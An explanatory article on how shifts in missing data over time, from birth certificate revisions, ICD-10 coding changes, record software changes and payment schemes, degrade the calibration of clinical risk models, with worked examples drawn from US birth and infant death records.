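# Changing Missing Data and the Accuracy of Clinical Risk Models in Later Years

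## What a clinical risk model is and how records go missing

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death or readmission to hospital. Statisticians build the model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and hospitals, insurers or public health agencies then apply it to later patients. Record-keeping usually changes in the meantime. Forms add or drop questions, hospitals change their software, and clerks get better or worse at filling in some items. These changes alter the data that go into the model even if patients are exactly as sick as before.

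US birth records are a useful example because they are public, cover millions of births a year, and are linked to infant deaths. For every infant who dies before their first birthday, the states send the matching birth and death certificate numbers to the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which joins the two certificates into one record. A risk model takes its inputs from the birth certificate and its outcome from the death certificate. Ely and Driscoll (2026), in *Infant Mortality in the United States, 2024*, counted 20,048 infant deaths that year among 3.6 million births, or 5.52 per 1,000.

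### From a birth certificate to a decision

Risk factors for infant death tend to travel together. Mothers who get no prenatal care are also more likely to be poor and uninsured, as CDC pointed out in its report on deaths in 2013. So a model weighs several inputs at once. The usual starting point is logistic regression, the most frequent baseline in the 46 publications covered by a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Here is a toy version with invented coefficients:

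$$\eta = -6.5 + 1.5\,w + 0.5\,s + 0.1\,m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Here $w$ is how many kilograms the baby weighs below 3.5 kg (zero for heavier babies), $s$ is 1 if the mother smoked and 0 if not, and $m$ is the month of pregnancy in which prenatal care began. The total $\eta$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

For a baby of 3,500 grams whose mother did not smoke and had her first prenatal visit in month 2, the total is −6.3 and the predicted risk of death is 0.18%. For a baby of 1,500 grams whose mother smoked and had her first visit in month 4, the total is −6.5 + 3.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −2.6 and the predicted risk is 6.9%.

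A probability becomes a decision once somebody sets a threshold. If every baby with a risk of 5% or above gets extra follow-up visits, only the small baby gets them. If that baby's mother were a non-smoker but nothing else changed, the total would drop to −3.1 and the risk to 4.3%, so the baby would not get the extra visits.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, built a real model of this kind, a logistic regression with twelve inputs, including birth weight, smoking and month of first prenatal care. They fitted it to 300,000 births from 2013, which included 1,660 deaths, and tested it on 100,000 births from 2014, which included 561 deaths. They too used a threshold of 5%, which they call illustrative and not an established clinical policy. At that threshold, a version fitted to 141,345 of the 2013 births flagged half of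 the babies who died, and about one in five of the babies it flagged died.

### How to tell whether the probabilities are any good

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank patients correctly by risk. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Foo and Chang's model reached 0.854 on the 2014 births, so in about 85% of random pairs of one baby who died and one who survived, the baby who died had the higher predicted risk.

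AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by predicted risk. Adding a constant $b$ to every log-odds multiplies every odds by $e^b$ but doesn't change the ranking, as *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. A model could therefore predict about four times too many deaths without any change in its AUROC.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates, and two numbers usually summarise it. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of a dementia risk score, gives the standard definitions. The calibration intercept is the $\alpha$ that makes this equation fit the new data best, where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and logit means log-odds:

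$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \text{logit}(\hat p)$$

The ideal intercept is zero, and a positive one means the predictions are too low. For example, a model that gives every baby a risk of 0.5% in a year when 1% die has an intercept of about 0.7. The calibration slope is the $\beta$ in a second fit, $\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha' + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p)$, and ideally equals one. If the slope is 0.5, two babies whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 100 have true odds that differ by a factor of only 10, so the model's predictions are too extreme. Foo and Chang found an intercept of 0.009 and a slope of 0.965 on the 2014 births, both very close to ideal.

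A model can have a good calibration intercept and slope and still predict poorly for some groups of patients. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes a model of low birth weight, fitted to 188 births, that left out the interaction between smoking and the mother's weight. Its intercept was near zero, its slope was near one, and it passed almost every test. Its errors were concentrated in particular groups of mothers, so an overall average did not reveal them.

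The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. A baby with a predicted risk of 7% adds 0.07² = 0.0049 to the sum if it lives and 0.93² = 0.86 if it dies. When the outcome is rare, giving every baby the same low risk also produces a low score, so a Brier score needs a baseline for comparison. Foo and Chang's score was 0.0043, while giving every baby in their test sample a risk of 0.56% would score 0.0056.

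Unlike AUROC, the Brier score gets worse when a model is badly calibrated. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026), a study of child deaths in Bangladesh, includes a logistic model trained with extra weight on deaths because they were rare. Its raw probabilities were far off, and correcting their level and spread cut the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.029 without changing the order in which the model ranked the children.

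Ageing models seem to lose calibration more readily than discrimination. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covered 15 studies of clinical models over time. All 11 that checked calibration found that it had worsened, but only 3 of the 12 that checked discrimination found a decline. The review included only studies that tested a remedy, so 11 out of 11 probably overstates how common the problem is. Because AUROC measures only discrimination, anyone who tracks it alone can miss a loss of calibration.

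### Three ways for a smoking answer to go missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what their chance of being missing depends on. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) restates this classification, which is based on Donald Rubin's work from 1976. In the notation used here, $M=1$ means that a mother's smoking answer is missing, $X_o$ is the set of items recorded on her certificate, $X$ is all her true characteristics, including the unrecorded one, and $Y$ is the outcome.

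- *Missing completely at random*: $P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M)$. A scanner fault wipes the smoking answer from one certificate in fifty, whoever the mother is.
- *Missing at random*: $P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M \mid X_o, Y)$. The name is confusing, since the gaps do follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on recorded things. Suppose that mothers without prenatal care often arrive already in labour and nobody gets round to the smoking question. Among mothers with the same prenatal-care entry, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have a gap.
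- *Missing not at random*: the hidden value itself still matters. Smokers leave the question blank more often than non-smokers do, even among mothers whose certificates match in every other respect.

No one can tell from the records alone whether smoking status is missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing answers.

For prediction, it matters at least as much whether a value's absence is related to the outcome. This relationship is called *informative missingness*, and it can occur even when values are missing at random, because that definition lets $M$ depend on $Y$. In an emergency room example from Catoire and colleagues, a patient with a serious brain injury may be unable to say which medicines she takes, so patients with a blank medication field are more likely to have such an injury.

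Birth weight behaves the same way, and the effect is enormous. According to CDC's *User Guide to the 2024 Period/2023 Cohort Linked Birth/Infant Death*, the weight was originally missing for 5.1% of the infants who died and for 0.09% of all births. The Center fills most of these gaps with the weight from a similar record, which leaves 926 births with no weight at all. Here is how those babies fared in 2024:

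| Recorded birth weight | Births | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 g or more | 3,317,928 | 2.03 |
| Under 2,500 g | 310,080 | 42.40 |
| Not stated | 926 | 173.87 |

A missing birth weight is a worse sign than a low one. Of the 161 deaths in the "not stated" row, 153 occurred in the first week of life, presumably many of them before anyone had weighed the baby.

### Gaps that carry a label and gaps that do not

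All of this assumes that the analyst can see which values are missing, which is often true. In the birth file, the field for daily cigarettes runs from 00 to 98, and 99 means "unknown or not stated". For the start of prenatal care, 01 to 10 give the month, 00 means no care, and 99 again means unknown. Separate reporting flags, coded 0 or 1, show whether an item was reported, and CDC tells users to treat blanks as unknown. This is *flagged* missingness. The analyst still has to handle the codes carefully, because the toy formula would treat a 00 as the earliest start to prenatal care when it means the mother had none.

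When missingness is *unflagged*, a missing value looks the same as a real "no" or zero. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from a regional healthcare provider. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, only 40.5% had a vaccination tag in their electronic record, while CDC data for the region put the true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably got their shots at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider never received the records. Nothing in the provider's data distinguishes those patients from people who had refused the vaccine.

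For the 1,500-gram baby in the toy model, this kind of gap is enough to change the decision. If the mother smoked but the record has "no" because nobody asked, the model predicts a risk of 4.3% instead of 6.9%.

Analysts can also create the problem themselves by filling gaps with assumed values. A 2005 study of Colorado births, *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome and prenatal maternal smoking*, excluded 5,835 records with unknown smoking status but coded several other gaps as the presumed lower-risk answer. It counted 865 babies of unclear gestational age as term and 67 mothers of unknown age as 18 to 34. These records were so few among ten years of births that they can hardly have changed the results. But this kind of recoding removes the flag that marks a value as missing, and users of the cleaned data cannot restore it.

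### When the later year is different

*Dataset shift* is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it later runs on. Guo and colleagues trace it to changes in patients, medical practice and administration. The administrative changes include new record software and new coding habits. They also point out that researchers define the subtypes of dataset shift inconsistently, so it helps to define them exactly.

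In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the risk for any given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. If twins become more common, there will be more small babies, but a baby of 1,500 grams with a given history will be in no more danger than before. In *concept shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, a new treatment for immature lungs might halve the risk of death at 1,500 grams.

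*Missingness shift* leaves both of these alone. Zhou and colleagues define it with a mask $\xi$, a list with a 1 for every value that made it into the record and a 0 for every value that did not. The recorded inputs are $\tilde X = X \odot \xi$, the true inputs multiplied item by item by the mask, so a hidden value turns into a zero. Missingness shift occurs when

$$P^{\text{train}}(X,Y) = P^{\text{later}}(X,Y) \quad\text{but}\quad P^{\text{train}}(\xi \mid \cdot) \neq P^{\text{later}}(\xi \mid \cdot)$$

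The joint distribution of true inputs and outcome is the same in the training year and the later year, and only the way values go missing differs. Suppose 10% of mothers smoke in both years, but the form records 90% of them in the training year and 50% in the later year. Recorded smoking then falls from 9% to 5% of births, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

In the recorded data alone, this can look like either of the other shifts. Zhou and colleagues prove that it reduces to covariate shift when missing values are flagged, provided the gaps arise independently or depend only on fully recorded items, while without flags the risk attached to a recorded "no" can change. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a closely related shift, in which a change in clinical practice alters what gets recorded and when, and treats it as a combination of covariate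 and concept shift in the observed data.

The mismatch can be present from the start. Catoire and colleagues point out that it can arise when developers fill gaps in their training data with measurements that won't be available at the bedside.

### Why a random split cannot show it

A common way to test a model is to set aside a random fifth of the records, fit the model to the rest and measure its accuracy on the part set aside. If all the records come from one year, this test cannot detect missingness shift. Both parts went through the same forms, clerks and software, so the mask $\xi$ has the same distribution in both. In the smoking example, the form records 90% of smokers in both parts, and the later year's rate of 50% does not enter the calculation. A bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under the old way of recording.

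An alternative is to test the model on later records. *A machine learning approach to estimating preterm infants survival*, published in 2018, kept its 2015–2016 data out of model development to avoid overestimating how well the predictor generalises. Foo and Chang's test on 2014 births follows the same principle, but 2013 and 2014 are neighbouring years, so the test can only detect changes in recording between them. If calibration worsens in a later-year test, the cause could be sicker babies, better treatment or a new form. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these causes, so somebody also has to look at how the records were made.

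## Why records become more or less complete from one year to the next

Foo and Chang fitted their model to births from 2013 and tested it on births from 2014. Between those two years, the share of US births with a known smoking status rose from about 86% to about 94%. The share rose because six more states had switched to a new birth certificate and the national file had begun to include Michigan's answers, not because mothers had become more willing to answer.

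Most changes in missingness have routine administrative causes like these. To work out how such a change might affect a model, an analyst needs to know which items are recorded more or less often, and for which patients.

### A new birth certificate, one state at a time

The National Center for Health Statistics publishes a national standard birth certificate, but each state decides when to adopt a new version. The Center revised the standard in 1989 and again in 2003. Only Pennsylvania and Washington used the 2003 version in its first year. Twelve states were using it at the start of 2005, 22 at the start of 2007, and 33 plus the District of Columbia at the start of 2010. The next table combines figures from the Center's *User Guide to the 2013 Natality Public Use File* and *User Guide to the 2014 Natality Public Use File*.

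| | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| States on the 2003 form on January 1 (plus DC) | 41 | 47 |
| Share of US births in those areas | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Births outside those areas | 383,656 | 150,413 |
| Share of births in areas with usable smoking data | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| Share of births in areas with usable breastfeeding data | 77.7% | 80.8% |

Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, Hawaii, Maine and West Virginia switched to the 2003 form in 2014. This made the national file more complete for every item it takes only from that form, including the mother's education, her height and weight before pregnancy, the month of her first prenatal visit, the time since her last birth, her infections, and who paid for the delivery. The switch did not change the coverage of birth weight, the number of prenatal visits or weight gain in pregnancy, because both versions of the form recorded these items in comparable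 ways.

Smoking data did not always become available when a state adopted the 2003 form. Michigan had used the form for years, but its smoking question matched neither standard version, so the 2013 file left out its answers. The 2014 file included them. Hawaii adopted the form in 2014, but that year's file still lacked its smoking data.

These gaps depend on where a mother lives, not on anything she did. If the file gave her state, an analyst could treat the data as missing at random, because the gaps would depend on a recorded item. But the public file has not included the mother's state since 2005.

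### How reporting flags separate two kinds of gap

A smoking answer can be missing because the mother's state didn't ask the question in a comparable form, or because the state asked and nobody filled in the answer. Reporting flags distinguish these cases. A flag of 0 means the mother's state is outside the reporting area for that item. A flag of 1 with an "unknown" code means the state reports the item but this record has no answer.

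The share of births with missing smoking data depends heavily on which gaps are counted. Among births in the smoking reporting area, the share with no answer fell only slightly, from 2.1% in 2013 to 1.7% in 2014. Among all US births, the share with no usable answer fell from about 14% to about 6%. The reporting-area figures are the right ones for judging how well hospitals fill in the form, but anyone who runs a model on all US births has to deal with the larger gaps.

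Flags don't explain every blank, because they are based on the state where the mother lives, while the form depends on the state where she gives birth. If a mother from a state with the new form gives birth in a state with the old one, her record has a flag of 1 but the item is blank. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, this happened for 0.3% of births in the revised area in both years.

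The Center also uses flags to exclude poor-quality data, so coverage can shrink without any state changing its form. In 2014 it excluded Michigan's breastfeeding answers, which the 2013 file had included, because the state's question was worded differently from the national standard. Breastfeeding coverage still rose that year because the six new states outweighed the loss of Michigan.

The system for marking missing items has also changed. The documentation for the National Center for Health Statistics' *2003 Period Linked Birth/Infant Death Data Set* describes separate flags for items such as prenatal care, but a code of 8, "item not on certificate", for tick-box items such as medical risk factors. A program that checks only the flags would miss the 8s.

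The position of an item in the file can also change. In the public birth files, each record is a line of characters, and each item occupies fixed columns. Birth weight started in column 463 in the 2013 file and in column 504 in the 2014 file. Both files have 775 characters per record, so a program written for the 2013 file that checks only line length would accept the 2014 file and read birth weight from the wrong columns.

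### Items that keep their name but change their content

A new form can also change the answers people give. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, the share of mothers recorded as starting prenatal care in the first three months typically falls by at least 10 percentage points in the first year after a state adopts the 2003 certificate. A drop that large in the same year is unlikely to mean that mothers actually started care later. The new form requires the date of the first visit, and the Center recommends that hospitals copy it from the prenatal care record. An analyst who joined the old and new columns would find few blanks and no sign that the form had changed.

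Recorded diabetes rates, by contrast, rose by close to a third, on average, as states switched from the 1989 form to the 2003 form. In states that had not switched, or had switched at least two years before, they rose by less than 7% a year. The 1989 form had a single box for diabetes, while the 2003 form has one for diabetes before pregnancy and another for diabetes that begins during it. The Center attributes the jump partly to better reporting, but says that doctors may also have paid more attention to diabetes and that the disease may have become more common.

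If the Center is right about reporting, this is a fall in *unflagged* missingness. Some mothers with diabetes had what looked like a real "no" on the old form, and more of them have a "yes" on the new one. The change affects only mothers with diabetes, and you can't detect it by counting blank fields.

The clearest break comes from a change in how the Center measures the length of pregnancy. Until 2013 its standard measure started from the mother's last period. From 2014 it used the obstetric estimate, the birth attendant's best judgement of how far along the pregnancy was. Here is what each method gives for the share of babies born before 37 weeks:

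| Method | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| From the last period | 11.39% | 11.32% |
| Obstetric estimate | 9.62% | 9.57% |

The preterm birth rate is almost the same in both years if either method is used consistently. But the standard figures for the two years use different methods, so comparing them shows a fall from 11.39% to 9.57%. The files contain the results of both methods, so an analyst can avoid this mistake by using the same one for both years.

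Sometimes an item is dropped from the published data. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Natality Detail File, 2014* documents two rounds of removals. Starting with 2007 births, the public files no longer included anaemia, ultrasound and alcohol use, which were only on the 1989 form. Starting with 2011 births, the Center also removed education, prenatal care and detailed type of delivery for states still using the 1989 form, because the answers were not comparable with those from the new form. Fourteen states had not yet adopted the new form at the start of 2011. The national file would lose these items for those states even if their hospitals kept recording them as before.

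The 2014 file omits another group of items because of concerns about their quality, including treatment to stop early labour, fetal intolerance of labour, significant birth injury and "other previous poor pregnancy outcome". Reports of that last item had risen markedly in Minnesota in 2013, after the state's instructions wrongly linked miscarriages and abortions to it. A model that uses any of these items can run on 2013 births, but the 2014 file has no values for them.

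### The same items, filled in better or worse

Completeness also depends on the people who fill in the form, and a new form can make them worse at it for a while. The number of prenatal visits is on both versions of the certificate, so the switch should not have affected it. Here is the percentage of births with no answer in the six states that were new in 2014:

| State | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
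| Alabama | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Arizona | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Arkansas | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Hawaii | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Maine | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| West Virginia | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The share of missing data rose in four of the six states, and in Arkansas it nearly quadrupled. Maine is slightly harder to interpret because it had already begun using the new form during 2013. Nationally, the share fell from 3.0% to 2.8%, so the national average doesn't reflect the increase in Arkansas. Data from six states over one year are not enough to show that new forms usually have this effect, but they do show that a revision can add new items to the file while making an old one less complete.

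The share of missing data can change just as much in states that did not change their form. In Nevada, the share of birth records missing the number of prenatal visits fell from 12.9% to 2.4%. In Georgia, the share missing smoking answers fell from 16.6% to 7.4%. In Virginia, that share rose from 25.6% to 28.9%, and the National Center for Health Statistics advises caution with many of the state's items. Virginia had under 3% of US births in 2014 but, by a rough calculation from the state figures, nearly half of the missing smoking answers in the reporting area. If Virginia fixed this problem, the national share of missing smoking answers would fall by almost half in a single year, and users of the public file could not trace the improvement to one state.

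Some information is missing more often for certain families. In 2014, birth certificates lacked the father's age for 12.4% of all births, but for 31.8% of births to mothers aged 15 to 19. Certificates often lack the father's details when the parents are not married. A state that tries harder to identify fathers, as several have done to enforce child support, would therefore fill in more records for young and unmarried mothers than for other mothers.

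Other gaps are concentrated among the sickest babies. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, based on signs such as heart rate and breathing. Hospitals record it five minutes after birth, and the 2003 form requires a second score at ten minutes only if the first is below 6. So about 98% of births have no ten-minute score by design. Among the babies who should have had one, the score was missing for about 40% in 2013 and 35% in 2014. The overall share of blanks barely changed, because these babies make up only about 2% of births.

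Birth weight shows the same problem over a longer period. In the 2003 linked file, before the Center filled any gaps, birth weight was missing for 3.85% of the infants who died and 0.09% of all births. By 2024 the rate among infants who died had risen to 5.1%, but the overall rate was still 0.09%, so an analyst who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

### Marital status and a California law

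Items in birth records can become less complete over time. Marital status was one of the most complete items in 2013, when it was missing for 0.05% of births in the areas that asked the mother directly. In the 2023 birth file, it is missing for 389,278 of 3,487,664 singleton births, or 11.2%.

Marital status is missing because California law prevents its release for individual births. The National Center for Health Statistics has therefore left it out of the public files for these births since the 2017 data. The restriction covers every birth in California, including births to mothers who live elsewhere. California had 12.6% of US births in 2014, so the restriction could easily account for nearly all of the gap in 2023.

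These mothers' answers never reach the people who use the file, so the gap has nothing to do with whether a particular mother is married or wanted to answer. It can still be related to infant death, because mothers in California differ from mothers elsewhere in many ways. If a model had an extra input for "marital status missing", that input would in practice indicate whether the baby was born in California.

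The Center has also changed how it fills gaps in this item. Before 2003 it recorded every mother of unknown marital status as married. Since then it has recorded her as married if the father's age is on the certificate and as unmarried if it isn't. This rule applied to 1,746 births in 2013 and 3,049 in 2014, too few to matter nationally. New York State, outside New York City, does not ask about marital status directly. It infers that a mother is unmarried if there is a paternity acknowledgement or if the father's name is missing. Better recording of fathers' names there would change the recorded marital status of mothers, even if nobody had married or divorced.

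### New categories

A field's meaning can change even when the field is complete in both years. Starting with 2023 births, the Center moved "Latin American" from the category "Central and South American" to "Other and unknown Hispanic", to match the Census Bureau. If a mother gave that answer in 2022 and again in 2023, her two records would have different codes. A model that uses the detailed Hispanic categories would put her in a different group each year, but the change would not affect a model that uses only "Hispanic" or "not Hispanic".

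An earlier change was similar. From 2003 to 2012, mothers who ticked more than one Hispanic origin on the new form were classified as "other Hispanic". Since 2013, the Center has assigned each mother at random to one of the origins she ticked.

The reporting of race took longer to change because it depended on the states. In 2003, six states let mothers report more than one race. By 2014, 49 states did, and all have since 2016. During the changeover, the Center also published a "bridged" race, which assigned each multiracial mother to a single group so that old and new records were comparable. The linked birth and death file has not included bridged race since the 2020 data. A model that uses bridged race needs a replacement input, and the change matters most for mothers of more than one race.

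### New ways of counting deaths

The completeness of the outcome can change too, which is harder to notice because analysts tend to treat deaths as fixed. In the linked file, a birth counts as an infant death only if somebody matches it to a death certificate. In 2003 the states and the Center failed to match 285 infant deaths, about 1%. Alabama and Florida matched all or nearly all of theirs, but Louisiana matched only 95.6% and New Jersey 96.6%. If a death is unmatched, the baby's birth record looks like a survivor's, and nothing flags the missing death. The Center gives the matched deaths extra weight to correct the totals, but this can't identify the babies whose deaths are missing.

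In 2019 the Center began calculating age at death from the date and time of birth on the birth certificate instead of the date of birth on the death certificate, which proved less accurate. The change moved 550 infants from "died at one day" to "died at less than one day". This would not affect a model of death in the first year, but it would add 550 deaths to that year's data for a model of death in the first 24 hours, for no medical reason.

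A much larger change affected records of mothers' deaths. The 2003 version of the standard death certificate added a question on whether a woman who died was pregnant or had been pregnant in the past year. States adopted this certificate on a different schedule from the new birth certificate. Only five reporting areas used it in 2003. Pennsylvania and Washington did not, although both already used the new birth certificate. According to CDC, ten states were using the new death certificate by January 2004, and two more adopted it during that year.

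Counted maternal deaths rose as the pregnancy question spread to more death certificates. Some of the extra deaths were real ones the old form had missed, and others came from mistaken answers, especially for older women. Federal statisticians later recalculated the 2018 rate under the rules of 2002, before the question existed, and got 8.7 deaths per 100,000 births instead of the official 17.4. The 2002 rate was 8.9, so the rate had barely changed in sixteen years when counted the same way.

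### Diagnosis codes and record systems

No national guide lists every change in hospital data, so analysts often have to reconstruct what changed. One change with a known date came on October 1, 2015, when US hospitals and insurers switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the system of codes they use for diagnoses. The number of codes rose from about 14,000 to nearly 70,000. For example, diabetes codes used to start with 250, and codes for type 2 diabetes now start with E11.

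Suppose a readmission model has an input for diabetes, and its program sets that input to 1 if it finds an ICD-9 code starting with 250. After US hospitals switched to ICD-10 in October 2015, new diagnoses no longer match, so the program records them as no diabetes. Nothing marks these values as missing, and the error affects everyone with the disease. If the program searches the past twelve months of records, the loss is gradual. In January 2016, only the last three months use the new codes, so the program still finds patients with an older diagnosis. By October 2016, it finds nobody. A table that translates old codes into new ones fixes most of this, but many codes have no exact counterpart.

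Changing the record system can have the same effect inside a single hospital. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software in its intensive care units. The old system stored heart rate under item number 211 and the new one under 220045. Nurses still measured heart rate, but a program that looked only for item 211 would have found no heart rates for new patients. Models trained on the old item numbers lost accuracy after the change.

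### A new question at the front desk

The vaccination records that Zhou and colleagues described could suddenly become more complete. They had tags for 40.5% of tested adults, in a region where 75.7% to 90.3% were vaccinated. If the tested adults were typical of the region, roughly half of the vaccinated patients had a tag, and between 59% and 84% of the patients without a tag were vaccinated. A missing tag therefore more likely meant "vaccinated somewhere else" than "unvaccinated". People who come for a test may be less vaccinated than their neighbours, but the gap between the tagged share and the regional vaccination rate is too wide for that to easily explain all of it.

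Now suppose the provider tells its receptionists to ask every patient about vaccination at check-in. If patients answer truthfully, the share with a tag could rise from about 40% to 76% or more within weeks, even if nobody is newly vaccinated. The patients who gain a tag all got their shots elsewhere. Those still without one are now mostly unvaccinated, whereas before the change most patients without a tag had been vaccinated elsewhere.

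### Paying doctors to write things down

Financial incentives can also make records more complete. In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid general practices for meeting targets. Several targets rewarded practices for recording risk factors such as smoking status and blood pressure. This gave practices a reason to fill gaps in their records, especially for patients with long-term conditions that the scheme covered, such as diabetes and heart disease.

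The payments also gave doctors a new reason to ask about smoking. Before 2004, a doctor might have recorded a patient's smoking status mainly when it seemed relevant, such as when the patient had a cough. Having any answer on record was therefore a mild sign of illness. Once practices ask nearly everyone, a recorded answer no longer suggests illness. The patients whose smoking status is still missing are more likely to be those who rarely see a doctor, some because they are healthy and others because they have trouble getting care.

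## How a change in missingness makes predictions wrong

A clinical risk model predicts a patient's risk from the values in their record. It might predict 10% for patients recorded as smokers and 3% for patients recorded as non-smokers. If a new form or payment scheme causes some patients to be recorded differently, each group will contain different people, and the old predictions may no longer be accurate. The size of the error depends largely on whether the records flag missing values and on why the values are missing.

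### When a missing answer looks like a "no"

Suppose 20% of 10,000 patients smoke. Over the next year, 200 of the 2,000 smokers (10%) and 160 of the 8,000 non-smokers (2%) return to hospital. In the training year, the form records a random half of the smokers as smokers and everyone else as a non-smoker.

The recorded non-smokers are then 8,000 real non-smokers and 1,000 hidden smokers. Between them they have 160 + 100 = 260 readmissions, a risk of 2.89%. A model fitted to these records predicts 2.89% for anyone with a "no", which is exactly right in the training year. Here is what happens if the form later records more or fewer of the smokers:

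| Share of smokers recorded | Patients with a "no" | Readmissions among them | Actual risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (training year) | 9,000 | 260 | 2.89% | 2.89% |
| 100% | 8,000 | 160 | 2.00% | 2.89% |
| 25% | 9,500 | 310 | 3.26% | 2.89% |

When the form starts recording every smoker, only non-smokers remain in the group not recorded as smokers, and the model overpredicts their risk. If the form instead records fewer smokers than before, more of them fall into that group and the model underpredicts its risk. Across all 10,000 patients, the model predicts 431 readmissions when the form records every smoker and 324 when it records a quarter of them. The true number is 360 in both cases.

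The general formula for the risk behind a recorded "no" is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{"no"}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)\,r_1 + (1-\pi)\,r_0}{1-\pi s}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients who smoke, $s$ is the share of smokers the form records, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the risks for smokers and non-smokers. A change in $s$ alone is enough to change the answer. The effect is small for rare risk factors. If only 1% of patients smoked, the risk behind a "no" would be 2.04% with half of them recorded and 2.00% with all of them recorded.

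Complete recording also raises the AUROC, the most common measure of accuracy, from 0.59 to 0.68, because the model can now pick out every smoker. But its predictions for the 8,000 non-smokers, who are four fifths of the patients, are 44% too high. If the hospital offers follow-up calls to anyone with a predicted risk above 2.5%, it will now call all of these non-smokers, even though their real risk is 2%.

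The prediction for recorded smokers stays correct in this example only because the form misses smokers at random. Suppose instead that doctors ask about smoking mainly when a patient has a cough, so that recorded smokers have a risk of 12% and unrecorded smokers have a risk of 8%. Once doctors ask everyone, the risk among recorded smokers falls to 10%, and the model overpredicts both for them and for patients not recorded as smokers.

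When a factor protects patients, the error goes the other way. In the COVID-19 records that Zhou and colleagues described, 40.5% of patients had a vaccination tag. Suppose that 80% were actually vaccinated, and that 1% of vaccinated and 4% of unvaccinated patients become severely ill (these risks are invented). About two thirds of the patients without a tag are then vaccinated, so the untagged group's risk is 2.0%. If receptionists start asking everyone about vaccination, the only patients without a tag are the unvaccinated, who have the highest risk, 4%. The model still predicts 2.0% for patients without a tag, so the better records make it underestimate their risk by half.

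### When one field empties and another fills up

Most models have several inputs, and a change in how one is recorded can also make the weights on the others wrong. Zhou and colleagues show this with two small linear models that predict a number $Y$. Every variable has an average of zero, and a missing value appears as a zero with nothing to mark it as missing. They measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The natural baseline is the variance of $Y$, which is the error from always predicting the average.

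In the example with *redundant* inputs, two fields, $X_1$ and $X_2$, hold the same quantity $Z$, and $Y$ is $Z$ plus random noise. In the training year, $X_1$ is missing with probability $1-\epsilon$ and $X_2$ with probability $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. In the later year these rates swap. The best weights on the two fields are

$$\beta^{\text{train}} = \frac{(\epsilon,\; 1-\epsilon)}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon^2}, \qquad \beta^{\text{later}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon,\; \epsilon)}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon^2}$$

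With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the training model gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.11 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.99. In the later year $X_2$ is nearly always blank, so the model multiplies a column of zeros by 0.99 and almost ignores the column that holds the same information. Write $D$ for the denominator of these weights, $1-\epsilon+\epsilon^2$. The extra error, compared with the best weights for the later year, is then

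$$\sigma_Z^2\,\frac{(2D-1)(4D-3)}{D^2}$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of $Z$. If the noise is negligible, the training model's error in the later year is 73% of the variance of $Y$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 97% at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The best later model would have errors of 10% and 1%. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the training model does no better than always predicting the average.

This is roughly what happened at Beth Israel Deaconess when heart rate moved to a new item number and the old models gave the new field no weight.

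The example with *confounded* inputs is worse. Here $X_2 = aX_1 + \text{noise}$ and $Y = bX_1 + cX_2 + \text{noise}$, and each noise term has a variance of 1. In the training year both inputs are complete, and the best weights are simply $b$ and $c$. In the later year $X_1$ is always missing. The best weight on $X_2$ is then

$$c + \frac{ab}{a^2+1}$$

because $X_2$ now has to stand in for $X_1$ as well. The old model keeps using $c$.

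For example, let $X_1$ be how sick a patient is, $X_2$ the dose of a treatment, and $Y$ how badly the patient does. Sicker patients get more treatment ($a = 3$), sickness makes the outcome worse ($b = 3$), and treatment makes it better ($c = -1$). If sickness disappears from the records, the dose also serves as a proxy for it. A high dose then suggests a worse outcome because the patient is probably very sick, and a better one because treatment helps. These effects nearly cancel, so the best weight on the dose is −0.1. The old model still uses −1, so it predicts excellent outcomes for the patients with the highest doses, who are mostly the sickest.

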